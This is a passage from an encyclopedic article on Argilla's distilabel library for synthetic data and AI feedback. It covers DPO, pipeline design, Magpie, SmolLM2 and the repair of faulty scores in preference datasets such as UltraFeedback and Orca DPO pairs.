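# distilabel: Argilla's library for synthetic data and AI feedback

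## AI feedback and the origins of distilabel

distilabel is an open-source Python library for producing the data on which developers train language models. The Spanish company Argilla first released it in 2023. A developer who uses the library connects several language models into a pipeline, in which some models write instructions and responses and other models rate or compare the responses. The result is a dataset for training a further model. AI feedback is the usual name for ratings, rankings or critiques of text that a language model writes instead of a person, and Argilla built distilabel to make AI feedback practical outside research groups.

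### Training on responses and on preferences

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). At this stage, the model may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Further training turns it into an assistant. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects instruction data, meaning prompts paired with responses, and adjusts the model until it gives those responses a high probability. For a prompt x and a response y, training reduces a quantity called the loss, −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response.

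SFT gives a model examples to copy but doesn't show which of two passable responses is better. A preference pair does this with two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people provide the labels, and the developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of any response with a single number r. Training pushes r(chosen) above r(rejected) by raising σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

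All of this takes a great deal of human work. Lambert recounts in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that in the method's early days only people could write good enough responses or give reliable comparisons. Model-written data was far cheaper and easier to revise, and it spread as models improved. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early large-scale use of it. Talavera Cepeda (2023) describes the method in *Synthetic data for LLM fine-tuning and alignment*, a post on Argilla's blog. A model checks its own answers against a list of principles written by Anthropic's staff. A language model also picks the best of several completions, and training then continues as in RLHF but with the model's choices in place of people's, which is why it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

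A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. The developer prompts it with an instruction, one or more responses and a set of criteria, such as truthfulness or how well the response follows the instruction, and asks for a score or a ranking. A program then extracts the score from the judge's text. When the judge has rated several responses to the same prompt, the developer can binarise the ratings, which means converting them into one preference pair, for instance by taking the top response as chosen and a lower one as rejected. According to Lambert, LLM judges became dependable with GPT-4-class models, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 are too unreliable to generate or supervise training data.

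In Lambert's assessment, model-written data has largely replaced human data for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic studies find that AI preferences perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. distilabel's first version concentrated on preference data, where the case for replacing people was and still is less settled than for SFT.

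### Direct preference optimisation

Much of the interest in AI preference data came from a method that made such data easier to use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

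Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began, usually after SFT. Each fraction divides a response's current probability by its probability at the start. The logarithm of this fraction, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely (logarithms are natural throughout). The square bracket is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. σ is again the logistic function. β is a positive constant set by the developer, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. The formula has the same shape as the one for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward.

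If training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, the bracket equals 5. With β = 0.1, the argument of σ is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. The loss on this pair has fallen from about 0.69 before the first update, when the two models were identical and the bracket was 0.

Now suppose the judge swapped the labels by mistake. With the same model and the same two responses, the bracket is −5, σ(−0.5) is about 0.38 and the loss is about 0.97. Training reduces the loss by increasing the bracket, which with swapped labels makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one. The slope of the loss with respect to the bracket is about 0.038 in size when the labels are right and about 0.062 when they are swapped, so the wrong label has about 1.6 times as much weight in training as the correct one.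 The better the model already separates the two responses, the larger this ratio becomes.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. If a judge mislabels a fraction p of many similar pairs, the pushes from correct and incorrect labels balance when β times the bracket equals log((1 − p)/p). With one label in five wrong, that is about 1.39, or a bracket of about 14 when β = 0.1. The model still ends up favouring the better responses, but its preference stops at a finite strength. With half the labels wrong, the balance point is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Scattered errors therefore weaken training without reversing it. Training reverses only on kinds of response that the judge gets wrong more often than right, which a consistent bias could cause. This holds whether the judge is a person or a model.

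### Why a maker of annotation tools built the library

Before distilabel, Argilla's business centred on human judgement. Its main product, also called Argilla, is a tool that engineers and subject experts use to build and correct datasets together. In June 2023 the company added Argilla Feedback, an open-source system for collecting human feedback on language models at scale (Argilla, 2023). A few months later it was writing distilabel, which collects feedback from models.

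Argilla's developers explained why they built distilabel in the README (a software project's introductory document) for version 0.1.0, available on the package's Python Package Index page, *distilabel*. Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, and Tulu, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, had shown that DPO on AI feedback could produce powerful open models. Both used UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-rated responses. Researchers were also actively working on models built specifically to judge, including JudgeLM and Prometheus. Argilla thought companies lacked a robust implementation of these methods that their engineers could use to build datasets for their own purposes. The first version of distilabel offered one. In its worked example, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote responses to five instructions, and a judge compared the responses on how well they followed each instruction. The judges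 were mostly OpenAI models at that stage, and the roadmap listed open replacements as future work.

Directly below that example, the developers warned, "beware these AIF dataset are imperfect" (AIF stands for AI feedback). They advised users to send the data to Argilla for human review and supplied the few lines of code needed. The advice suited the company commercially, since every dataset made with distilabel gave users something to review in Argilla's other product. But the company also had evidence for it. While reviewing the data for Notus, its own 7-billion-parameter model, the team had found what Talavera Cepeda calls a strong mismatch between the overall scores and the quality of the responses.

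The same concern influenced how the library generated instructions. Self-Instruct is a technique for expanding a small set of seed instructions into a large one. In some methods of this style, a model writes the instruction and the response together, so a nonsensical instruction leads to a bad response. distilabel's version produced only instructions, so the user could remove the poor ones, by hand or with a program, before any model answered them. Talavera Cepeda summarises the division of labour as distilabel for generating data and Argilla for curating it.

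Talavera Cepeda raises the known objection that synthetic data drawn from the same distribution as the best current model will not advance the state of the art. This matters less for the users Argilla had in mind. A company that adapts a small open model to its own field wants to bring that model closer to a stronger one, and human-written data on the same scale costs much more than synthetic data.

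### Releases, owners and maintainers

Argilla created the GitHub repository on 16 October 2023 and published the first release that autumn. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. More releases quickly followed. According to the change logs in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of distilabel*, version 0.2.0 added support for Prometheus as a judge and a randomised order of responses, and version 0.4.0 added a function for binarising preference data.

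These early versions allowed at most two language models, one to generate and one to label. That was enough for a simple preference dataset but not for published methods such as DEITA, which needs several models and more complex steps, so the developers rewrote the library from scratch. Version 1.0.0, announced on 17 April 2024 in Argilla's *Distilabel* (2024), allowed pipelines with any number of connected steps. It also made the integration with Argilla, the company's other product, optional. The integration had been built into every pipeline up to version 0.6.0, but users now add it only when they want human review.

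Two months later, on 13 June 2024, Vila Suero (2024) announced Argilla's sale to Hugging Face in *Argilla is joining Hugging Face*. Hugging Face runs the main public platform for sharing open models and datasets, and the two companies had worked together for about a year and a half, on Notus among other projects. Hugging Face had approached Argilla about the sale. Metz (2024) reported a price of 10 million dollars in *Hugging Face CEO says he hears from 10 AI founders a week*, for Bloomberg. All 13 employees joined Hugging Face, and Argilla was to continue under its own name as an independent team.

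Development continued for some months under the new owner. Version 1.4.0 added support for OpenAI's batch service, which halves the cost of calls to its models, and 1.5.0 added image generation. Version 1.5.3, a small maintenance release in early 2025, corrected a typo, changed how the library checks for images, and fixed pipelines that froze when several copies of a step ran at once.

The team later left the project. A copy of the README from April 2025 has no notice about maintenance, but one had been added by August. Ecosyste.ms' *distilabel* entry for a modified version of the library, kept by the French company LightOn, preserves that notice. It says that the original authors "have moved on to other projects" and plan no new features, bug fixes or updates, and it asks for new maintainers. Ecosyste.ms' *distilabel* entry for the original repository preserves a later version from about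 November 2025, which says that a group of community members has joined as collaborators and is working towards the next release. Until that release, the notice directs users to the repository's "develop" branch for the latest fixes.

The volunteers have a lot to take over, since three of the four people listed as the project's authors made 590 of its 777 commits, or about three quarters, according to Ecosyste.ms. Most of the other contributors made only a handful each. In May 2026, version 1.5.3 was still the newest on the Python Package Index, more than a year after its release. In June 2026, pepy.tech listed 306,879 downloads in total and 10,583 in the previous 30 days. Those figures include downloads by automated test systems, which can download a package many times a day, so they are a poor guide to the number of users.

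On 3 September 2026, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about 12.93 billion dollars. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the expected completion date as the first half of 2027.

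## How a distilabel pipeline works

A distilabel pipeline is a short Python program that passes rows of data through a series of steps. Each row has named columns, and most steps read some columns and add new ones. The steps form a directed acyclic graph, so data can branch and rejoin but never returns to an earlier step.

### Steps, tasks and models

Every pipeline begins with a generator step, which Argilla defines as one that produces data without needing input. It usually loads an existing dataset and involves no language model. An ordinary step receives rows in batches. Its developer specifies the columns it needs, the columns it adds and the code that processes the rows. In an example from Argilla, the step combines an instruction and a response into a conversation.

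A global step waits for all the rows and processes them together. Argilla recommends it for work that depends on the whole dataset, such as training a model or computing an overall statistic. The final filter of DEITA, a method for selecting a small but varied training set, is a global step because it checks whether each row resembles any other in the dataset, including rows in other batches.

A task is a step that calls a language model. It builds a prompt from the row, sends it to the model and extracts the values of the new columns from the answer. The user chooses the model separately by giving the task a backend, an object that handles the connection to the model. Some backends connect to commercial services such as OpenAI's, and others run open models on the user's own machines. The user can therefore replace an expensive judge with a cheaper one without changing the rest of the pipeline.

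### One prompt in a preference pipeline

Suppose that a dataset has a column called `prompt`, and that one row asks "How much is 2+2?". The developer wants two of three models to answer each prompt and a fourth model to judge the answers. Once the loader, the three writing tasks and the last step exist, the rest takes a few lines:

```python
group = GroupColumns(columns=["generation", "model_name"],
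                     output_columns=["generations", "model_names"])
judge = UltraFeedback(llm=judge_model)

load_prompts >> sample_n_steps(2) >> writers >> group >> judge >> make_pair
```

The `>>` operator connects one step to the next. The first half of the chain follows an example in Argilla's *Execute Steps and Tasks in a Pipeline*, which uses models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google as the writers. The loader renames `prompt` to `instruction`, as the writing tasks require. The routing function `sample_n_steps(2)` then sends the data to two of the three writers, chosen at random. Each writer stores its response in a column called `generation`, which produces two versions of the row. `GroupColumns` merges them into one row with a list of the two responses and a list of the models that wrote them.

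The judge reads the instruction and both responses, then adds a list of ratings and a list of rationales (short explanations). The last step uses the ratings to form a preference pair, marking the higher-rated response as chosen and the other as rejected. If the two ratings are equal, the row contains no preference and the developer should drop it.

The 2+2 question comes from *UltraFeedback*, Argilla's documentation of the judging task, and its two responses are "4" and "and a car". Llama 3.1 70B rated them 5 and 1 for honesty. For helpfulness, it rated them 1 and 5, although its rationales described "4" as correct and the other response as irrelevant. Given the helpfulness ratings, the pipeline above would have made "and a car" the chosen response.

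Both examples used structured output, which makes the model answer in a fixed format such as JSON so that a program can read the ratings reliably. The answers can still be wrong. Anyone who read the rationale would notice the contradiction, but DPO uses only the preference pair.

### Running a pipeline

distilabel checks that the steps fit together before it calls any model. If the loader in the example didn't rename its column, the run would stop at once with an error listing the missing `instruction` column and the available columns. According to Argilla's *Pipeline*, the reference page for the source code, the check also covers missing settings and batch sizes. It can't detect a column with the right name but the wrong contents. To look for this problem, the user can do a dry run, which by default sends a single row through the whole pipeline.

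In a full run, distilabel processes rows in batches, and the user can set the batch size for each step. In one of Argilla's examples, the loader sends ten rows at a time and the writing tasks take five. A routing function chooses models once per batch, so all the prompts in a batch of ten go to the same two models. Users who want the models to vary more often need smaller batches.

Model calls take time and money, so distilabel saves results during a run. A user who stops a run with Ctrl+C can resume it later from the same point, though pressing the keys twice may lose some batches. The library computes a short fingerprint from a pipeline's steps, their settings and their connections to check whether it has run that pipeline before. Since version 1.4.0 it has also cached the outputs of each step, according to Ecosyste.ms. So a developer who changes only the judging step can reuse the responses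 already generated.

Other features help with large models. Replicas are copies of a step that divide its batches among them. Load stages, new in version 1.5.0, let the user choose which steps are in memory at the same time. If the model that generates text and the model that judges it don't both fit on the same hardware, they can run one after the other. For jobs that need several machines, distilabel can run on Ray, an open-source system for distributing Python programs over a cluster.

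When a pipeline finishes, it returns a Distiset with the output of every step that has no successor. One command uploads the Distiset to the Hugging Face Hub, together with the pipeline file and the log of the run. The pipeline file lists the steps, connections and settings, so another user can load it and rerun the pipeline. The Distiset can also include the models' raw answers from before parsing, which help trace a strange rating to its source.

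Argilla presents reproducibility as one purpose of this design. The procedure is easy to repeat, but a second run will produce different data. In Argilla's example, the models write at a temperature of 0.7, so they choose each token partly at random, and the router also picks models at random. With hosted models, the provider may also change or withdraw the model behind a name. Users can avoid this problem with open models by keeping a copy of the weights.

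By default, distilabel caches a pipeline's results. If the user runs an unchanged pipeline twice on the same machine, the second run loads the first run's data from the cache, so the identical output doesn't show that the pipeline is reproducible. To measure how much the data varies between runs, the user has to turn the cache off and repeat the model calls.

### Published methods as tasks

Researchers often publish data-generation methods as prompts with code for their own experiments. distilabel's developers rewrote several of these methods as tasks that fit into any pipeline. The table gives the main ones in simplified form.

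| Method | Input | What the model does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | A seed text or topic | Writes new instructions | Instructions without responses |
| Evol-Instruct | An instruction | Rewrites it to be harder or different | A new instruction |
| Deita scoring | Instructions, with or without responses | Rates the complexity of the instructions or the quality of the responses | Scores for the DEITA filter |
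| UltraFeedback | An instruction and several responses | Rates each response | Ratings and rationales |
| Prometheus 2 | An instruction, one or two responses and a scoring guide | Grades one response or picks the better of two | Written feedback with a grade or choice |
| CLAIR | An instruction and a response | Improves the response with minimal changes | A revised response, to pair with the original |
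| APIGen | Descriptions of software functions | Writes a request and the function calls that answer it, then checks that the results fit | Requests with tested function calls |
| Magpie | Nothing, or a general description of the assistant | Writes an instruction and then answers it | A conversation |

Prometheus 2 is a judge model, while the other methods work with general models. Evol-Instruct makes an instruction harder in several ways, such as adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. CLAIR addresses a weakness of ordinary preference pairs, whose two responses may differ in length, style and content at once, by making nearly every difference part of the improvement. APIGen has the strongest check of the eight because a program runs the function calls, so the data doesn't depend on a model's opinion alone.

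Argilla also changed the UltraFeedback method, which originally used separate prompts for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Argilla added a fifth aspect, "overall-rating", which uses a single prompt for a general assessment, and made it the default. For 10,000 instructions, this takes 10,000 judge calls instead of 40,000, but the user loses the separate scores, which could show that a response was, say, helpful but untrue. A dataset made with the task's default settings contains ratings from Argilla's prompt, not from the prompts behind the original UltraFeedback dataset.

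### Magpie

A chat model takes its input in a fixed layout, called the chat template, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. Normally a program inserts the user's message between the markers and the model generates the assistant's response. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model generated a user request, because a language model continues whatever text it receives and a request followed that marker in Llama 3's training data.

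The program stops the model at the end of the request. It then inserts the request into a complete template, and the same model writes the response. Each repetition produces a different conversation without seed instructions. For a longer conversation, the program adds another opening marker after the response, and the model writes the user's next message. The smaller Llama 3 sometimes failed to stay in the user's role, so the researchers added a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) to counter this. System prompts can also steer the requests towards a subject such as mathematics or a language such as Chinese.

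Magpie needs direct control over the text the model receives. Services that accept only finished messages add the markers themselves, so the method mainly suits open models. It works even on models not trained to predict the user's side of conversations. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models still memorise the kinds of instructions they see, but didn't test this.

The method is cheap. Generating a million conversations with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 154 hours on a server with four graphics processors (GPUs) and cost roughly $1.10 per thousand conversations. Generating the responses took all but 3.5 of those hours.

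The researchers then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model on 300,000 filtered conversations and compared it with Meta's chat version, which had more than 10 million training examples. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the Magpie model won 25.1% of comparisons and Meta's won 22.9%, after a correction for length. Meta's model led by 20.6% to 18.9% on the harder Arena-Hard test, and was far better at the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, scoring 71.7% against 47.9%. More than half of the Magpie requests were for information and few involved reasoning, so a developer who wants other skills has to ask the chat model for requests that involve them. Adding 150,000 conversations on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the Magpie model's GSM8K score to 63.1%.

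### Magpie-Ultra and SmolLM2

Magpie-Ultra is the best-documented large dataset built with distilabel's version of this method. Magpie-Align, the Magpie researchers' page on Hugging Face, lists Argilla's first edition as 50,000 unfiltered conversations from Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest Llama model. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later edition of a million three-turn conversations, in which system prompts kept a balanced mix of subjects. Two of distilabel's main developers co-wrote the paper.

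Several smaller models filtered the data. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, checked the quality and safety of the instructions. The reward model ArmoRM scored the conversations, and another model found near-duplicates by comparing meaning. About 431,000 conversations went into SmolTalk, a collection of 1.1 million examples for the supervised fine-tuning of SmolLM2, Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model.

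To compare datasets, the team trained the same SmolLM2 base model for one pass over each. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In MT-Bench, an LLM judge scores conversations out of ten.

| Training data | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 30.0 | 1.02 | 42.9 |
| UltraChat | 27.3 | 4.66 | 30.4 |
| Magpie-Pro (multi-turn) | 31.7 | 5.40 | 20.6 |
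| Magpie-Ultra | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 |
| Magpie-Ultra and three task-specific sets | 48.2 | 5.28 | 19.9 |
| Full SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 |

Magpie-Ultra gave the best IFEval score of the four general datasets, but it did no better than Magpie-Pro on MT-Bench, even though a much larger model generated it. It was also weak in mathematics, as Magpie datasets usually are, which the team corrected by adding two existing mathematics datasets.

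The jump to 48.2 on IFEval came from three further datasets that the team made with distilabel. It calls for some caution because one of them, Smol-Constraint, consists of instructions with constraints similar to those in IFEval. The team generated 550,000 of these instructions with a targeted system prompt. Removing contradictory instructions and wrong responses left about 56,000, and the team then deleted roughly a third of those because their wording overlapped with the test. The remaining 36,000 still train the model for the kind of question in IFEval, though they don't repeat its questions.

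After two passes over SmolTalk and a round of DPO, SmolLM2 scored 56.7 on IFEval, ahead of Llama 3.2 1B (53.5) and Qwen2.5 1.5B (47.4). Qwen scored higher on GSM8K, with 63.3 against SmolLM2's 48.8. The DPO round, which used AI preferences from UltraFeedback, made little difference to SmolLM2, and the instruction data mattered much more. After DPO, MT-Bench went from 6.11 to 6.13 and IFEval from 57.1 to 56.7, while MATH, a harder mathematics test, rose from 19.6 to 21.0.

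### FinePersonas and the Synthetic Data Generator

Models that receive the same prompt many times tend to give similar answers. FinePersonas, which Argilla released in 2024, addresses this with short descriptions of imagined people. A developer adds a different persona to each prompt, and the model writes from that person's point of view. For SmolTalk, Ben Allal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write varied emails, tweets, LinkedIn posts and notes using these personas and a similar collection, PersonaHub. The same model then produced about a million summaries and 600,000 rewritten versions. About 101,000 of the summaries and 56,000 of the rewritten versions went into the final dataset.

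Argilla's Synthetic Data Generator has a graphical interface for people who don't want to write code, but it is less flexible than a pipeline written in Python. *SyGra* (Pradhan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) compares such tools and rates the generator's support for complex workflows as partial and distilabel's as full. Version 1.5.0 of distilabel added a ready-made pipeline, based on the generator, that produces instruction data and can be run with three lines of Python.

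### Open R1

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a fully open attempt to reproduce the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses distilabel in its data generation script. A small sample pipeline uses a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU to write four solutions to each of ten mathematics problems. To generate data with the full DeepSeek-R1, the team ran distilabel with Ray on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each.

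The project later released several datasets of R1's solutions, including Mixture-of-Thoughts, with 350,000 verified examples in mathematics, coding and science. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size, scoring 52.7 against 51.3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition but 89.0 against 93.5 on MATH-500. Hugging Face doesn't specify which of the released datasets came from the distilabel script, so these results are weak evidence for the library. They do show a use of distilabel that needs no LLM judge, since a program can often check a mathematical answer or run code.

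### Comparisons by rival developers

SyGra is a competing framework from the software company ServiceNow. In comparing the two, Pradhan and colleagues write that distilabel supports complex workflows, quality ratings and agents (models that use tools), but lacks low-code authoring, a graphical interface and reusable sub-pipelines. SyGra also allows loops, so a model can revise a response until a judge accepts it, whereas a distilabel pipeline can't send data back to an earlier step. They list distilabel as producing only text, although version 1.5.0 had already added image generation.

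Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare distilabel with CuratorKIT, their own library at Lexsi Labs. They give distilabel full marks for its range of tasks, quality scoring and removal of duplicates. Their main criticism is that distilabel saves a description of the whole pipeline, while CuratorKIT records every operation on every row and the reason for each rejection. This slightly overstates the difference, since a row from the preference pipeline above does include the names of the writers and the judge's rationales. But distilabel keeps no comparable record of why a filter removed a row.

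The CuratorKIT team also objects that distilabel can rate truthfulness but doesn't compare a response with its source document. CuratorKIT makes this comparison and tries to repair the responses that fail. In the team's tests, filtering the training data raised a model's score for overlap with reference answers by 3.1% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model had generated the data, but by only 0.5% when an 8-billion-parameter model had.

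Both teams had an interest in finding gaps that their own software fills, and both comparisons are checklists of features. Neither team ran distilabel in its experiments, so it is unknown whether the missing features would improve the training data.

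## Preference datasets built or repaired with distilabel

Argilla worked on four widely used preference datasets in late 2023 and early 2024. It used distilabel to varying degrees, and not at all for UltraFeedback, the oldest of the four.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Judge | Size | Role of distilabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Six public datasets | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | About 64,000 prompts | None |
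| Orca DPO pairs | OpenOrca | An OpenAI model against Llama 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 12,859 pairs, or 5,922 after filtering | Judging |
| Capybara DPO | Multi-turn conversations | Open 7B models | GPT-4 Turbo | Over 7,000 pairs | Writing and judging responses |
| OpenHermesPreferences | OpenHermes 2.5 | Three per prompt | PairRM | About a million comparisons | Writing one of the three responses |

Current models far exceed the scores Argilla reported at the time, but those scores are still useful for comparing datasets on the same starting model.

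### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), a group led from Tsinghua University, describe the dataset in *UltraFeedback*. Its 63,967 instructions come from six public sources. About 20,000 are from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and 10,000 each are from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The rest are from FLAN, a large set of language tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, two sets of questions likely to elicit false answers.

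For each instruction, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then read all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for every score. In a separate call for each response, it also wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10.

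Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the mean of the aspect ratings and another on the overall scores, mixing the same three other preference datasets into each. Across four sets of human comparisons, the first model matched human preferences 71.0% of the time on average and the second 69.9%, with most of the gap coming from one test set. The researchers suggest that separate aspects give a more precise assessment, or that GPT-4 rates more consistently when it sees all four responses together. Errors in the overall scores may also have contributed, since the paper first appeared in October 2023, a month before Argilla reported those errors.

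### The faulty scores and two repairs

Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B on pairs formed from the overall scores. Each pair used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025). *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) puts the training set at about 61,100 pairs.

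Argilla's team loaded this data into the company's annotation tool while starting work on distilabel. They sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen response and found many with a score of 10 but a highly negative critique. On 27 November 2023, dvsrepo (2023) reported in the GitHub issue *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that the cause was scores of 1 or less being turned into high ones, such as 10, 8 or 7.5. GPT-4 had apparently recognised the bad responses, but the dataset recorded its scores incorrectly.

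A colleague ran a small sentiment classifier over the critiques to find the affected responses, and it flagged about 1,800 cases with a score of 10 and a negative critique. The classifier also made mistakes. For example, it rated a critique telling a model that it had "provided no output" as 99% positive, perhaps because of the polite tone. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* puts the number of problematic examples at about 2,000.

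An invented example shows the effect on a preference pair:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 10 (should be 1) |
| Response B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 8 |

Ranking by overall score makes A the chosen response. B then has a one in three chance of being the rejected response, in which case DPO trains the model to prefer a bad response to a good one. Ranking by the mean of the aspect ratings instead puts B well above A.

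Argilla therefore ignored the overall scores and binarised the dataset by the mean. OpenBMB, the research group that publishes UltraFeedback, repaired the overall scores at the end of December 2023. It changed each score of 10 to 1 if the response's aspect ratings were low, kept it if they were high, and then rescored the cases in between. Under this rule, response A's overall score would drop to 1 and B would win by either measure.

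Argilla's method changed the chosen response in about half of all cases, although 2,000 faulty examples are only about 3% of the dataset. Most of the changes therefore came from using a different measure of quality, the mean rating. A response rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same mean as one with four 4s, so a response can be chosen even if it fails completely on truthfulness. *Helpful or Safe?* examines a similar loss of information about safety.

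UltraFeedback also included prompts from TruthfulQA, a common benchmark, so models trained on it had already seen test questions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out. Hugging Face's page *preference datasets for dpo* lists Argilla's versions of the dataset, including a "cleaned" one without these prompts. Another version pairs each chosen response with every rejected one instead of a random one, which gives up to three pairs per prompt.

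### Notus-7B

Argilla tested its new pairs by training Notus-7B on them. Notus-7B started from the same SFT model as Zephyr-7B and used the same DPO recipe, so only the preference data differed. The original AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The leaderboard average covers seven academic tests, including the four in the lower rows of this table.

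| Benchmark | Notus-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | 91.42 | 90.60 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.30 | 7.34 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard average | 52.89 | 52.15 |
| ARC (school science) | 64.59 | 62.03 |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 63.03 | 61.07 |
| GSM8K | 15.16 | 12.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.37 | 57.45 |

Argilla presented Notus as surpassing Zephyr and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AlpacaEval. Its lead over Zephyr is equivalent to about seven of the benchmark's 805 prompts, and its lead over Claude 2, which scored 91.36%, is equivalent to less than one. On MT-Bench, Notus and Zephyr, both 7B models, scored almost the same, while Claude 2 scored much higher, at 8.06.

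The academic tests favour Notus somewhat more. Both models had trained on TruthfulQA prompts, so their scores on that test are unreliable. Without it, Notus averages 52.6 and Zephyr 51.3. But Argilla had changed half of the chosen responses, and such a small difference suggests that many of the old and new choices were about equally good. The experiment also can't separate the effect of removing faulty scores from the effect of switching to aspect ratings. Argilla recognised this and left open whether the scores, once repaired, would work better than the aspect ratings.

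### Orca DPO pairs

Argilla used distilabel for its next dataset, which was based on Intel's Orca DPO pairs. To build those pairs, Intel had taken prompts and responses from OpenOrca, where the responses were written by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer the same prompts. Intel always labeled the OpenAI model's response as the chosen one, without using a judge to compare the two.

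UltraFeedback had already given Argilla reason to doubt this rule. Google's Bard had a higher mean rating in the dataset than the open model Vicuna-33B (4.12 versus 3.95, according to Stanford's AIMS Lab). But when a user asked for answers in the character of Shrek, Vicuna agreed to play the part and got a 5, while Bard wrote only "Ogre." and got a 1.

Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial for an early version of distilabel, describes how the team checked Intel's pairs. The responses already existed, so the pipeline needed only an LLM judge. A short program shuffled the two responses in each pair, since LLM judges can favour a response because of its position. GPT-4 Turbo then rated both and explained its ratings.

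The judge rated Intel's chosen response higher in about 7,000 pairs, the rejected response higher in about 2,000 and the two equally in about 4,000. By these ratings, Intel's rule was wrong in more than one in five of the pairs that weren't tied. The number of ties may be slightly too high, because the tutorial's code also counts a pair as a tie if the judge's answer contained no ratings.

Argilla swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 2,000 pairs and kept the original labels in separate columns. For training, it removed ties, pairs whose chosen response scored below 8, and pairs whose prompts closely resembled GSM8K problems. This left 5,922 of the 12,859 pairs.

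The GSM8K check compares the words in two texts, giving more weight to rare ones, and flags a prompt if the similarity is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged several near-copies, including a problem about a hotel room with only the name "Lizzy:" added at the front. The tutorial says the check uses GSM8K's test data, but the code loads the training questions, so a test question could have stayed in the dataset.

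Argilla again reused an existing recipe for the training experiment. The developer Maxime Labonne had trained OpenHermes 2.5, a 7B chat model, with DPO on Intel's original pairs and published the result as *NeuralHermes 2.5*. Argilla's *distilabeled OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* gives the results with the new pairs. The Nous average combines four collections of tests, mostly multiple-choice.

| Preference data for OpenHermes 2.5 | Nous average | GSM8K |
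|---|---|---|
| None | 52.42 | 26.08 |
| Intel's original pairs | 53.51 | 61.30 |
| Argilla's pairs, no ties, chosen score above 5 | 54.02 | 65.13 |
| Argilla's pairs, no ties, chosen score at least 8 | 54.04 | 66.34 |

Intel's pairs raised the Nous average by 1.1 points, and Argilla's version added another 0.5. The stricter score filter barely changed the average. The final model trained for 200 steps on about 3,200 pairs, little more than half of the filtered data. NeuralHermes used the same recipe and presumably trained on about as many of the original pairs, which makes this a fair comparison of the two datasets' quality.

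A short round of DPO on general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model enough mathematics to explain the more impressive GSM8K results. The original OpenHermes may have been able to solve many of the problems but failed to give its answers in the format the test required. The five-point difference between Intel's pairs and Argilla's is better evidence that the cleaning helped, though each figure comes from a single model and the missing check for test questions matters most on this benchmark.

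### Capybara DPO

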